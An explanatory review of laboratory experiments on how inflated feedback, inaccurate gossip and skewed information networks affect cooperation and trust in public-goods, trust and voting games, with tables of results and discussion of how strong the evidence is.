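Players can compare feedback about their own group with what happens in that group. Before the first round they have nothing to compare it with, and information given then can influence how a group starts. Engel, Kube and Kurschilgen (2011), in *Can we manage first impressions in cooperation problems*, tested this with four-player groups over ten rounds. They first ran the game without any special information. They then showed later groups, before play began, graphs of average contributions in selected earlier groups. Some players saw groups that had cooperated well, and others saw groups that had cooperated badly.

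Players in this game could pay to punish one another after seeing everyone's contributions. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's income for the round, and the target could then pay to punish back. Engel and colleagues chose these rules so that cooperation could either rise or fall. Without punishment, cooperation would probably have collapsed whatever the graphs showed, while punishment without retaliation would probably have sustained it.

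The graphs had a large and lasting effect, even though they described strangers whose choices did not affect the players' earnings. Unfavourable graphs lowered contributions from the start, and the groups did not recover, while favourable graphs kept contributions from declining. Kistler and colleagues, who used the result to plan their own experiment, put the difference between the two treatments at 6.3 units out of 20. Additional sessions confirmed that the information changed players' beliefs before play began. Players who had seen the uncooperative groups were much more pessimistic in their expectations.

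In the published version of their work, Engel and colleagues report that unfavourable information also made punishment much less effective, so a group that expected little cooperation lost part of its means of restoring it. Kurschilgen similarly said in the Max Planck Society's *Negative image of people produces selfish actions* (2011) that first impressions, especially negative ones, are hard to change.

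The effect was the same whether everyone received the information or only some players received it privately. It therefore seems to come from what a player expects of the others, and does not require her to think that they have seen the same good news. The information had to be surprising to change behaviour. Only bad news had an effect in a setting where people already cooperated, and only good news did in an uncooperative one. So favourable reports should help most where people expect little from one another, and do almost nothing where they already expect a lot.

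A good start may not sustain cooperation without some way to deal with free riders. *Beware of Broken Windows! First Impressions in Public-Good Experiment* reports that first impressions affected cooperation in games with no punishment, with punishment, and with punishment that risked retaliation. But managing those impressions was not enough to stabilise cooperation by itself. Individual exaggeration, by contrast, influenced players after every round instead of only once.

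### When the lie comes out

Anyone who repeatedly overstates feedback risks being caught, so Hoffmann and colleagues revealed the exaggeration after 20 rounds. Players saw the true average for those rounds next to the average they had been shown. They learned that the same kind of exaggeration would continue, and then played another 20 rounds with the same people.

After players learned that their feedback had been uniformly exaggerated, their contributions fell significantly below those of groups that had received accurate feedback throughout, although the two had not differed before. Players could now roughly correct for the exaggeration, so a lack of information cannot easily explain the drop. Lauer suggests that learning about the lie may have weakened people's sense of obligation. About 40 percent of these players rated the exaggeration negatively, both morally and for its effect on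 their earnings.

Contributions also fell after the experimenters disclosed the individual exaggeration, but they remained significantly higher than in the groups with accurate feedback. Players rated this lie more favourably than the uniform one on both counts. Those who thought it had been good for their earnings tended to find it more morally acceptable.

The two disclosures were not equally informative. Players under individual exaggeration learned that the figure on their screen had always been at least as high as their own contribution and would continue to be. They then knew that the feedback was inflated, but not by how much in any given round. Hoffmann and colleagues also had no groups that continued under individual exaggeration without learning about it, so their experiment cannot show how much of the fall was due to disclosure.

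The Hamburg experiment, published in 2016, filled this gap. In it, 196 people in 49 groups played two sequences of 20 rounds with the same partners. In the first sequence, the experimenters warned everyone that the feedback might be inaccurate, then gave it under the individual rule. Before the second sequence, they either revealed nothing, explained the exact rule and switched to accurate feedback, or explained the rule and kept using it.

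| Treatment in the second sequence | Groups | Average contribution, first sequence | First round of second sequence | Average contribution, second sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie continued without exposure | 16 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| Lie exposed, then accurate feedback | 17 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.1 |
| Lie exposed but continued | 16 | 11.2 | 8.7 | 6.6 |

Contributions did not decline over 40 rounds when nobody exposed the lie. When the lie was exposed but continued, groups gave about 4 units less in the second sequence than when it stayed hidden, a statistically significant difference. Groups that switched to accurate feedback gave an average amount between these two, not significantly different from either. With 16 or 17 groups per treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between telling the truth and continuing an exposed lie.

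The clearest sign that accurate feedback was better came right after the lie was exposed. Groups that knew their feedback would now be accurate started the second sequence at 11 units, as if little had happened, while groups that knew the lie would continue started at 8.7. The difference was only weakly significant, and contributions then declined at a similar rate in both sets of groups. Generous players cut back about as much when they saw a figure that might be inflated as when they saw proof that the others had given less.

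Low contributors also have less reason to give more when everyone knows the feedback is false. Under accurate feedback, a player who gives more can encourage generous players, because they will see a higher average. Under the individual rule, generous players see their own contribution whether or not she gives more, unless the average reaches theirs. In Hamburg, players who had given less than average tended to raise their contributions when the experimenters promised accurate feedback. When the false feedback continued after players knew about it, both high and low contributors tended to give less.

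### Who pays for the extra cooperation

The main objection to these lies is that the gain comes at the expense of the most generous players. In the group that gave 20, 12, 8 and 4 units, each member receives 17.6 units from the pot. The player who gave 20 ends the round with 17.6, less than the 20 she would have had if nobody had contributed. Under the individual rule, she sees a false report that the others gave 20 each, which would have earned her 32. The player who gave 4 earns 33.6 and receives accurate feedback.

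The same people often bear this cost repeatedly. In the first sequence in Hamburg, about a quarter of the players saw inflated feedback in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, while 22 percent saw it in no more than two. Inflated feedback resembles the lies in *Fooling the Nice Guys*, where generous players kept contributing because they believed the others' announcements. An authority that exaggerates feedback has better intentions than a free rider who lies about her contribution, but the deceived player loses money in much the same way.

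Defenders of inflated feedback can reply that the group still earns more overall, even if someone exposes the lie. Across both sequences in Hamburg, players gave 8.9 units on average if the exposed lie continued and 9.5 if accurate feedback replaced it. Groups that never received inflated feedback gave 5.9, significantly less than either. Each unit contributed adds 0.6 units to the group's total earnings, so these averages imply earnings of about 25.3, 25.7 and 23.5 units per person per round.

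The 196 participants in the main experiment's 49 groups could not have been assigned to the groups without a lie, so differences between the sessions or participants could account for part of the gap. However, Hoffmann and colleagues found the same advantage over accurate feedback after disclosing their individual exaggeration, so the whole difference is less likely to be an accident.

Higher average earnings do not show that the generous players gained, because that depends on how much each of them gave. Suppose a player gives 8 units when feedback is accurate and the group's average contribution is 5.9. She earns about 21.4. If overstated feedback raises the average to 11, she earns more than that as long as she gives less than about 16. A moderately generous player can therefore benefit from being deceived, because the deception also keeps other generous players contributing. Someone who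 gives nearly everything is likely to end up worse off, and the individual rule misleads her most.

The other part of the objection is that the benefit depends on ignorance, and here the evidence is less favourable to the defenders. Good examples lost their effect once players knew the selection rule, and a leader's secrecy did not help when players could guess her motives. Individual exaggeration kept some advantage after it was exposed, but contributions fell by about two-fifths in the Hamburg groups that knew the lie would continue. None of these experiments lasted more than 40 rounds or gave the person behind the feedback a reputation to lose.

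An authority might avoid some of these problems by withholding information instead of inflating it. *Designing feedback* cites an experiment by Neugebauer and colleagues in which players received no feedback and contributions stayed at their initial level for ten rounds. But Sass and Weimann found that contributions tended to decline even without feedback when the same people returned for repeated sessions.

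Lauer reports another experiment in which information was missing but not false. One member of each group led by example. In some groups only the leader could see what the followers gave, while in others the followers could see it too. Over the last ten of 20 rounds, groups gave 12.1 units on average when followers could not see one another's contributions, compared with 5.2 when they could. Followers who could not see what the others gave assumed it was almost as much as the leader, and did the same. There were only six groups of each kind, and the difference was not significant over all 20 rounds.

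The experimenters then had everyone contribute at the same time and showed them how much the others gave. Contributions fell in both sets of groups, and the difference between the sets shrank from 5.4 units to 1.6 over the next 20 rounds. Players lost their leader's example when they gained this information, so either change could have caused the decline.

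## The case that people discount unreliable reports and still cooperate

Inflated feedback keeps people contributing only while they believe it, and lies within a group can do damage because members stop believing honest claims too. A third view is that disbelief does less harm than this suggests. Readers rely less on doubtful reports but don't ignore them, and the people described in the reports still behave better because they know others may be talking about them.

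This view depends on two separate mechanisms. Discounting means giving a report less weight because it may be wrong. Reputational concern means behaving well because others may hear about it. A receiver in the trust game may return money because she expects the next sender to get a report of what she did, even if that sender will give the report little weight. She can't see how much weight it gets, so she may still worry about her reputation after senders have stopped trusting the reports.

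Some people give more when others might gossip about them, even if a good reputation cannot earn them anything in the game. Gossip here means any message about someone outside the conversation. Piazza and Bering (2008) found this effect on gifts to a stranger in a game played only once, and Beersma and van Kleef (2011) found it for contributions to a common pot.

### Four versions of a trust game

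Fonseca and Peters (2017), in *Will Any Gossip Do?*, tested both mechanisms with 288 people at the University of Exeter. They formed 24 networks of six senders and six receivers, who kept their roles for 15 rounds. The computer paired senders with receivers at random each round, but never paired the same two people twice in a row. A sender had 10 units per round. The experimenters tripled the transfers to half of the receivers and multiplied those to the other half by six, and a sender did not know which kind of receiver she faced. Players had no names or numbers, so a sender could learn about a particular receiver only from a message.

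Six networks played without messages. In the gossip treatment, each sender ended the round by writing to the next sender who would play with her receiver. She reported how much she had sent, how much the receiver had returned and which kind of receiver it was, and she could lie about all of it. In the treatment with factual summaries, senders wrote their reports to the experimenters, and the next sender got a correct summary from the computer. In the last treatment, a coin flip decided whether a sender saw the message about her new receiver or one about somebody else. Senders and receivers both knew about the coin flip, but senders never learned its result.

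| Treatment | Units sent, rounds 1–5 | Units sent, rounds 11–15 | Share returned, rounds 1–5 | Share returned, rounds 11–15 | Senders' average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 5.1 | 4.6 | 19% | 17% | 9.7 |
| Factual summaries | 5.6 | 7.1 | 33% | 38% | 15.0 |
| Gossip | 5.7 | 7.0 | 34% | 37% | 14.9 |
| Misdirected gossip | 5.7 | 5.6 | 26% | 28% | 11.1 |

Just over half of senders wrote something false at least once, and about 20 percent of all messages contained an error. That figure includes reports to the experimenters, in which errors were only about a third as common, so the rate among messages that other players read was probably somewhat higher. Yet gossip supported cooperation as well as factual summaries did. By the last five rounds, senders in both treatments passed on about 50 percent more than senders without messages, and receivers returned about twice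 as large a share.

Senders achieved this without believing every report. The next table shows how much they sent after reading that a receiver had returned a given share in the previous round.

| Reported share returned | Factual summaries | Gossip | Misdirected gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Up to 20% | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 20% to 40% | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| More than 40% | 8.7 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

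The gap between the best and worst reports was 6.6 units with factual summaries, 4.6 with gossip and 2.5 with misdirected gossip. Misdirected gossip was about the wrong person half of the time, so sensible readers would respond to it about half as strongly as to ordinary gossip, which is roughly what happened. As in van den Berg's experiment, a weaker response did not have to lower the average, because senders discounted bad reports as well as good ones. Senders came to rely more on ordinary gossip as the rounds went on, which suggests that they found it useful, but they did not come to rely more on misdirected gossip.

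### What misdirection changed

Misdirection made the messages far less informative. The correlation between receivers' reported and actual returns was 0.80 under ordinary gossip and 0.26 under misdirected gossip. After the first five rounds, senders trusted less than under ordinary gossip, and the amounts they sent did not differ significantly from those in networks without messages. From the start, receivers returned less than under ordinary gossip, but they returned significantly more than receivers in networks without messages throughout the game.

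Fonseca and Peters write in their abstract that they observed "greater trust and trustworthiness" with highly inaccurate gossip than with no communication. Their results support this for trustworthiness but not for trust. Senders passed on an average of 5.6 units with such gossip and 4.8 without messages, but with six networks in each treatment, the difference could easily be chance. The experiment was also too small to show that such gossip had no effect on trust. Total earnings were higher than without messages, but the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level.

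Senders may have trusted too little. Based on the averages, they got back about 0.94 units for each unit they sent when there were no messages, a small loss. They got back about 1.19 with misdirected gossip and about 1.77 with ordinary gossip. With either kind of gossip, receivers were reliable enough to make trust profitable on average, but senders made only limited use of this opportunity.

The receivers' behaviour is harder to explain by self-interest. When transfers were tripled, a receiver under ordinary gossip got about 19 units per round, so returning 40 percent cost her nearly 8. The next sender transferred 4.6 units more after a report that she had returned more than 40 percent than after a report that she had returned nothing, and this was worth about 14 units to her after tripling. Under misdirected gossip, returning 40 percent cost her nearly 7 units. A good report raised the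 next transfer by only 2.5 units, and the next sender saw the right report only half of the time, so her average gain was about 1.2 units, or less than 4 after tripling. Messages described only the latest round, so returning money brought her no benefit beyond the next transfer.

On these rough figures, a selfish receiver should have kept everything, but receivers under misdirected gossip returned about nine percentage points more than receivers nobody could gossip about. They may have overestimated how much the messages mattered, or disliked being described as selfish regardless of the effect on their earnings. Either explanation would mean that they cared more about their reputation than readers' behaviour justified.

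Fonseca and Peters mention that misdirected gossip might also help because a sender can still learn something about receivers in general from a message about the wrong one. This could raise or lower trust, depending on the message, but it does not explain why receivers returned more.

Fehr and Sutter reached a similar result independently in *Gossip and the efficiency of interactions* (2019). In their trust games, being watched by a third person was enough on its own to raise both trust and trustworthiness. When the observer could also send a message in her own words, trustworthiness rose further, even if some messages were misdirected. As Fonseca and Peters point out, the two experiments differed in how often messages were misdirected (20 percent of the time in one, 50 percent in the other), in whether the gossiper had money at stake and in whether she wrote words or numbers. Their agreement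 is therefore more convincing than a close replication would have been.

### Why simulations predicted more damage

Computer simulations had suggested that gossip would fail at error rates like those in Exeter. Roberts (2008) found in *Evolution of direct and indirect reciprocity* that cooperation suffered once random values replaced more than 30 percent of messages. If half the population cooperates, about half of those random values are correct by chance, so only about 15 percent of messages are wrong. Rauwolf and colleagues (2015) found that cooperation declined dramatically once more than 20 percent of messages reported cooperation as defection or the reverse.

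Part of the difference comes from what each study counted as an error. Each error in Rauwolf's simulation reversed a reputation, from good to bad or from bad to good. In Exeter, a message counted as inaccurate if any part of it was wrong, including the amount the sender said she had sent. Only 15 percent of messages misstated what the receiver had returned, and many of those still gave the right general impression.

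People also had reasons for their lies, whereas the simulated errors affected cooperators and defectors alike. When a receiver had returned something, but no more than a tenth of what she had received, 31 percent of messages made her look even worse. For receivers who returned more, the figure was between 10 and 15 percent. Among the senders who admitted lying, 53 percent said they had exaggerated bad behaviour to punish it, 26 percent said they had exaggerated good behaviour to reward it, and only 16 percent said they had lied to get ahead of other senders. A sender who reads that a selfish receiver returned nothing, when she returned a little, will make much the same decision as she would after an accurate report. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* also focuses on the gossiper's motive.

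Finally, the people who read the messages could adjust. A sender in Exeter who doubted a bad report could send 3 units instead of none and see what happened. The simulations instead compared agents who acted on gossip with agents who ignored it, to find out which kind would do better in the long run. A one-hour experiment with 15 rounds among the same 12 people cannot settle that, and it might not show the harm if acting on bad gossip slowly ruins those who do it.

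The simulations predicted the Exeter results much better when the errors were random. Misdirecting half of the messages closely resembles replacing half of them with random values, which is well beyond Roberts's threshold, and it removed most of the extra trust that ordinary gossip had produced. In the groups that Markussen and colleagues studied, a random error rate of only 10 percent reduced contributions. Their players could not avoid a suspected free rider, while a sender in a trust game can protect herself completely by sending nothing. Fonseca and Peters suggest that inaccurate gossip may be less effective where people cannot avoid one another.

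The effect of false information on cooperation also depends on who controls it. In *The value of reputation* (Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2012), cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma was substantially lower when players could buy and sell good reputations between rounds. Defectors could then buy a good name, which is the kind of error that helps them most. Gossipers in Exeter had little reason to give defectors a good name.

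### Lying to rivals

*Truth, Lies, and Gossip* (Peters and Fonseca, 2020) tested what happens when gossipers gain from misleading their readers. The 320 participants, recruited at the University of Queensland, played 20 rounds of the trust game in groups of 16, with every transfer tripled. Each sender wrote to the next sender about the receiver they shared. Each player was red or blue. In half of the groups, the senders of the colour that earned more over the whole game each won a bonus of five Australian dollars, so a red sender could help her team by misleading a blue one. In the other groups, colour had no effect on earnings.

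| Who wrote the message | Share of messages that were lies | Extra units sent if the message said the receiver had returned half rather than nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A rival, in groups with competition | 43% | 1.7 |
| A team-mate, in groups with competition | 20% | 3.4 |
| Any sender, in groups without competition | about 20% | 5.2 |

Senders were right to discount their rivals' messages most. They also seem to have discounted their team-mates' messages, although team-mates lied no more often than senders in groups without competition. Their suspicion of rivals may have spread to team-mates who did not deserve it.

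None of this measurably reduced cooperation. In groups with competition, receivers returned 34 percent of what they got, compared with 37 percent in the other groups, and the amounts sent did not differ significantly either. Receivers in both kinds of group said they cared what the next sender would think of them, and they expected the messages to matter about equally.

This result supports the view less strongly than it appears to, because the receivers did not know that the senders were competing. They knew only that senders' bonuses might follow different rules from their own. The result therefore shows that people can still care about their reputations when they are unaware of the lies told about them. In Exeter, where receivers knew about the coin flip, they returned less from the first rounds onward. Peters and Fonseca similarly argue that people struggle to work out how much gossip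 matters from the way others treat them, but quickly exploit its weakness when someone points it out. As with inflated feedback, part of the benefit depends on people not knowing how unreliable the information is.

Peters and Fonseca also classified lies by direction. Exaggerations make a trustworthy receiver look even better or an untrustworthy one look even worse, while misrepresentations do the reverse. Senders told far more misrepresentations to rivals than to team-mates, and said they did so to harm the reader. They usually said they exaggerated to help the reader or to give receivers what they deserved.

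Exaggerations and misrepresentations had opposite effects. In groups without competition, the more a receiver had returned in one round, the more she got in the next, and this link was stronger after an exaggeration than after a true message. After a misrepresentation, the link disappeared or turned slightly negative. Untrustworthy receivers earned least when a sender had exaggerated their selfishness and most when a sender had covered it up. Exaggerations may therefore reward cooperation as well as the truth does, or better. But senders chose when to lie, and they may have exaggerated mainly about receivers whose behaviour was unusually clear, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between groups with and without competition.

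The share of lies that mislead should depend on what gossipers stand to gain. *Nasty and Noble Notes* describes prisoner's dilemma experiments in which a gossiper's earnings could depend on those of the person she described. She could then gain by reporting that a defector had cooperated, because the next partner might then cooperate with him. If many gossipers in a group have such interests, they will produce more misrepresentations than the Exeter networks did, and readers will have good reason to discount nearly everything.

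### When gossip contradicts the facts

If people weigh reports sensibly, gossip should not affect someone who already has all the facts. Ralf Sommerfeld and three colleagues tested this in an experiment first published in 2007 and reprinted in Sommerfeld (2008), *Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View*. The 126 students, in groups of nine, took turns deciding whether to pay €1.25 so that another player would receive €2. The recipient could not repay the donor directly, but later donors might see the donor's record and reward the earlier generosity.

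When donors saw six of a player's earlier decisions, each additional generous decision raised the share of donors who helped by about 8.6 percentage points. In two later rounds, donors saw this kind of record together with a favourable or unfavourable comment. The comment appeared to come from another player, but the experimenters had prepared it in advance.

When donors saw only the record, 62 percent helped. A favourable comment raised this to 75 percent and an unfavourable one lowered it to 50 percent, both statistically significant changes. The difference between a good and a bad comment was as large as the effect of about three generous decisions out of six. According to Tierney (2007), in *Facts Prove No Match for Gossip, It Seems*, the experimenters had told donors that the commenter knew no more than the donors could see for themselves. Tierney adds that comments influenced donors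 even when the record was consistently mean or consistently generous, and that the commenter's own reputation made no difference.

This result counts against the view that people discount unreliable reports, because the donors followed a comment that deserved no weight. Unlike senders in a trust game, they didn't have to guess how reliable it was. Someone who wants to ruin a cooperator's reputation might therefore succeed even among people who have seen her cooperate.

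Sommerfeld suggested to Tierney that people rarely observe others fully and so may feel that they have missed something. Alternatively, donors may have wanted to agree with the group. That would fit the experiment by Bardsley and Sausgruber, in which players imitated people whose choices could not affect them. If so, donors may have doubted the comment but still followed it, and believing the gossip less would not have protected the person it described.

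The same students made less use of gossip when they had no other information. When donors saw only another player's comment on someone's record, the share who helped rose by about 2 percentage points for each generous decision in that record, which was not significantly different from zero. Donors treated generous people worse, and selfish people better, than when they saw the record directly. They may have discounted the comments because they knew that some commenters had seen only two of the six decisions, or the comments may have conveyed the record badly. In either case, people did not weight gossip by its value, since they responded weakly when it was their only information and strongly when it was redundant.

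### Several statements at once

People often hear about someone from more than one source. Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008), in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, repeated the donation game with 132 students in Kiel and Vienna. Each donor made three decisions without knowing they were about the same person: one after seeing the person's six earlier decisions, one after reading a single comment by another player and one after reading three comments by different players.

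Donors directed help to generous people most accurately when they read three comments. For each additional generous decision in a person's past, the share of donors who helped rose by 13.5 percentage points when they read three comments, 9.8 when they read one and 8.6 when they saw the record itself. These figures come from lines fitted to only six averages, some based on few donors, so the exact numbers are not reliable, but donors who read three comments clearly did no worse than those who saw the record.

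Donors then read mixtures of favourable and unfavourable comments that the experimenters had prepared, and they followed the majority. After two unfavourable comments and one favourable one, 32 percent helped, compared with 47 percent when the comments were evenly split and 71 percent after two favourable comments and one unfavourable one. Adding a third comment to the majority side made no significant difference. In a trust game at the end, senders also passed on more money when they had read better comments about the receiver, even though the comments described how the receiver had supposedly behaved in the donation game.

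A lone liar therefore has little power against an honest majority, which limits the damage that the 2007 result implies. But following the majority protects people only if most gossipers are honest. Sommerfeld and colleagues say that their gossipers lived in a "benign world", since none of them could gain by lying. In the Queensland groups with competition, 43 percent of messages to rivals were lies. If each message were false independently at that rate, at least two out of three messages from rivals would be false about 40 percent of the time, so consulting more rivals would help very little.

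*Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, a review of reputation research, points out that most gossip experiments either test only the threat of gossip or give participants no incentive to lie. These experiments show that people respond to being talked about, but they are weak evidence that gossip stays useful when the people spreading it have something to gain by lying.

### Cross-checking and catching liars

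Comparing several reports also works best when they come from independent witnesses. Three people who repeat the same rumour add no evidence for it. People seem to understand this to some extent. Hess and Hagen (2006), in *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity*, ran four experiments on what makes gossip believable. People believed gossip more when it came from several sources, and also when those sources were independent. Repetition alone made gossip more believable only to people who found it relatively uninteresting.

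In practice, readers may not be able to tell whether sources are independent. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* discusses lies about where information comes from. Someone who writes that "people say" a player cheated takes less responsibility for the claim, and nobody can punish the unnamed source. In an earlier study using written scenarios in several languages, Giardini and colleagues found that people were more likely to attribute information to somebody else when it was false. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* argues that gossip can support cooperation only if it contains real information, and examines cross-checking and social bonds as possible ways to keep it credible.

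A reader can also check a message against her own experience. In *Is It Costly to Deceive?* by Fonseca and Peters, 160 students in Exeter played 24 rounds as senders in networks of eight. The receivers followed strategies that earlier participants had written down, so each one behaved consistently. The four highest earners in each network won a bonus, which gave senders a reason to mislead one another. Of the messages they sent, 36 percent were lies. Players rated the accuracy of each message from 0 to 100, once when they read it and again after playing with the receiver.

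Before playing, participants mostly doubted claims that were far from the average, so they rated false criticism of trustworthy receivers as more accurate than the truth about them. After playing, they judged accuracy better. They rated true messages 34 points higher than flattering lies when the receiver had been untrustworthy, and more than 20 points higher than either kind of lie when the receiver had been trustworthy.

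Fonseca and Peters also counted ratings above 50 as judging a message honest and ratings below 50 as judging it a lie. On this measure players were right 62 percent of the time, significantly more often than chance. But about 64 percent of the messages were true, so a player who believed every message would have done just as well. The average ratings still show that players could tell truth from lies to some extent.

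False warnings were also harder to expose than false praise. Senders who believe false praise send money and discover the error, but those who believe a false warning send little or nothing, so they may never learn that the receiver would have treated them well. Mistaken distrust can therefore last longer than mistaken trust, even among people who learn from experience.

Catching liars would do more good if people also treated them worse. Fonseca and Peters first asked 82 people online to imagine trusting the person who had sent them a message, and the respondents generally said they would send less to a liar. In the laboratory, students played one last round for real money with the person who had written their most recent message, and they did not generally send less to liars.

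| What the message described | Message was true | Flattering lie | Critical lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trustworthy receiver | 5.9 units | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| An untrustworthy receiver | 2.8 units | 4.4 | 5.0 |

Students rewarded true praise with 5.9 units and punished false criticism of a trustworthy receiver with 3.5. But they gave only 2.8 units to someone who truthfully warned them about an untrustworthy receiver, compared with 4.4 to someone who covered up for one, though this difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.059). The average for flattering lies about trustworthy receivers comes from only three messages, and the average for critical lies about untrustworthy ones comes from only five.

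Students sent more to authors they believed to be honest, and also to authors who had said something nice, whether or not they believed it. Fonseca and Peters suggest that people may think better of those who speak well of others, or may give a gossiper some of the credit for a profitable round. Honest warnings allow senders to avoid bad partners, but people who give them may get less in return than people who flatter.

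## The case that who sees whom matters more than whether the information is false

On a fourth view of distorted information, accurate but partial information can change a group's decision as effectively as lies can. Suppose a group is evenly split over a decision, but four of the six people one member can observe are on the same side. All six are honest, so being able to spot lies would not help her, and she may conclude that the side with four is winning overall and give way.

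Network researchers study an extreme form of this called a majority illusion, in which most of the people someone sees hold an opinion that only a minority of the whole network holds. A few people can create the illusion if nearly everyone sees them. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* describes simulations in which networks were most susceptible when people with many connections tended to be linked to people with few. But an experiment on voting shows that a skewed view can also arise when everybody is equally visible.

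### A game about giving way

Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019), in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, recruited 2,520 people through an online labour platform. Each game divided 24 players into a purple party and a yellow party of 12 each. For 240 seconds, players could switch their intended vote between the parties while watching a poll of six players' current intentions. An influence network determined which six each player saw. The polls were accurate, and players knew that each poll covered only part of the group.

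A party won if it had more than 60 percent of the votes at the end, which meant at least 15 of the 24. Since each party had 12 members, it needed votes from at least three opponents to win. Each member of the winning party received $2 and each member of the losing party $0.50. If neither party passed the threshold, the game ended in deadlock and the players earned nothing from it.

The voter game tests whether people compromise when their interests partly conflict. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma because a player's payoff depends on which party wins, not on how she voted. Suppose purple has 14 votes just before the end. If one more yellow player switches, every yellow player gains $0.50 and every purple player gains $2. The player who switches earns as much as the yellow players who held out, so nobody profits from letting others make the sacrifice. The conflict is over which party gives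 way, so a deadlock is a failure to coordinate, not free riding, and response slopes from public goods games do not apply here.

Stewart and colleagues summarised players' behaviour as the probability of sticking with their own party, given what their poll projected and how much time was left. They estimated these probabilities from games in which every poll contained three members of each party. *Predicting Voting Outcomes in the Presence of Communities* (Bara, Lev and Turrini, 2022) lists the averages.

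| What the poll projects | Sticks with own party, early in the game | Sticks with own party, late in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Own party wins | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| Deadlock | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Other party wins | 59.8% | 57.4% |

Players compromised about 40 percent of the time when their poll projected a defeat, and rarely otherwise. In the University of Houston's *How Do Social Networks Shape Political Decision-Making?*, Stewart says a party has a huge advantage if the network leads more of its opponents to believe they need to compromise.

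### Measuring who sees whom

Since players respond mainly to which side is ahead in their poll, one extra opponent in a poll can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Stewart and colleagues built this into a measure called influence assortment. Let s be the share of a player's poll that belongs to her own party. Her influence assortment is then

a = s if s is at least 1/2, and a = −(1 − s) if s is below 1/2.

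It is positive if she sees mostly her own side and negative if she sees mostly opponents. A party's assortment, A, is the average over its human members. The influence gap in favour of party P over party Q is

G = A(P) − A(Q).

In the following example, each party has 12 members and everyone sees a poll of six.

| Players | Own party in poll | Opponents in poll | Influence assortment |
|---|---|---|---|
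| All 12 members of P | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 6 members of Q | 2 | 4 | −0.67 |
| The other 6 members of Q | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The average is 0.67 for P. For Q it is (6 × −0.67 + 6 × 1) / 12, or 0.17, so the influence gap is 0.5 in favour of P.

P has this advantage even though the parties are equally large and equally visible. The 24 polls have 144 places, and each party's members fill 72 of them, including 24 in their opponents' polls. P concentrates its 24 places on six opponents, who each see four members of P and expect to lose. Q spreads its 24 places over all 12 members of P, who each see only two members of Q and still expect to win. Half of Q's 72 places are in the polls of six of its own members, who see only Q members and need no persuading.

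Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts so that one party wins many seats narrowly while the other wastes votes on a few safe seats. Players' average behaviour shows how much this could matter. If everyone starts by supporting their own party, P can expect about 11.7 votes from its own members early in the game, 2.4 from the six members of Q who expect to lose and 0.2 from the other six. The total of 14.3 votes, or 59 percent, is almost enough to win. This calculation leaves out how polls change once people start switching, but it comes close to the 60 percent the full model predicts for this influence gap.

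The assortment measure is crude near an even split. The formula gives a player whose poll is evenly split an assortment of 0.5, but a player who sees very slightly more opponents gets almost −0.5. Stewart and colleagues nevertheless list games with evenly split polls as having zero assortment. The discrepancy doesn't affect the influence gap in those games, because both parties are in the same position.

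### What happened in the games

Stewart and colleagues varied the network but kept the payoffs and party sizes the same. In some games they replaced people with zealot bots, computer players that always intended to vote for their own party. They placed the bots so that one party would see more of its own supporters and the other would see more opponents.

| Network | Influence gap | Average vote share | Games with a winner |
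|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split polls | 0 | 48% for yellow | 55% |
| One party better placed | 0.5 | 57% for that party | 45% |
| Six bots, all for one party | about 0.5 | 53% for that party | 18% |
| Both parties see mostly their own side | 0 | 51% for yellow | 15% |
| Bots for both parties | 0 | 50% for yellow | 0% |

They ran 120 sessions, with at least 20 games for each network. The percentages fit 20 games for every network except the one with six bots on one side, where they fit 40.

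When one party was better placed, its average vote share of 57 percent was significantly above half (p = 0.003), and it won more often than its opponent (p = 0.02). If the reported 45 percent of games with a winner means nine out of 20, the p-value for winning would correspond to the better-placed party winning eight of those nine. These tests were one-sided, meaning they looked only for an effect in the predicted direction, so the evidence on winning is not very strong.

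One-sided bots had a smaller effect, although they produced about the same influence gap. Their party averaged 53 percent of the vote, significantly more than half (p = 0.002), but did not win significantly more often than its opponent (p = 0.2). Part of the three-point advantage may have come from the bots' own votes. Late in the game, people whose polls projected a deadlock stuck with their party about 91 percent of the time. Replacing six such people with bots that never switch would add about half a vote, or two percentage points, even if the bots influenced no one.

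The clearest effect was on whether groups reached a decision. When members of both parties saw mostly their own side, the share of games with a winner fell from 55 to 15 percent (p = 0.006). Neither party had an advantage, but few people on either side saw a reason to compromise. With bots on both sides, every game ended in deadlock.

The model did well on networks that were not used to estimate it. It predicted a winner in 47 percent of games with one better-placed party, 19 percent with one-sided bots, 18 percent with two insulated parties and 1 percent with bots on both sides. It overestimated the favoured party's vote share by three points in each case. This accuracy is better evidence for the explanation than any single test, because it suggests that people responded to their polls in much the same way wherever they were in a network.

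### Who gains from a skewed network

A party that expects its opponents to insulate their members has a reason to do the same, but both lose if both do it. Stewart and colleagues call this a group-level social dilemma and compare it to the prisoner's dilemma. This comparison can be checked against the payoffs. With evenly split polls, 55 percent of games had a winner, which works out to about 69 cents for the average player. With two insulated parties, the average player gets about 19 cents. When only one party was better placed, its opponents earned at least 22 cents on average, because 45 percent of those games had a winner and even the losing party then received $0.50.

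On these figures, the disadvantaged party would have earned slightly less by insulating its own members than by accepting its disadvantage. That makes the situation closer to the game of chicken, where each side does worst when neither gives way, than to a prisoner's dilemma. The difference is far too small to be certain with about 20 games per network. But it matters because the disadvantaged party should always retaliate in a prisoner's dilemma, while in chicken it may do better to accept its disadvantage.

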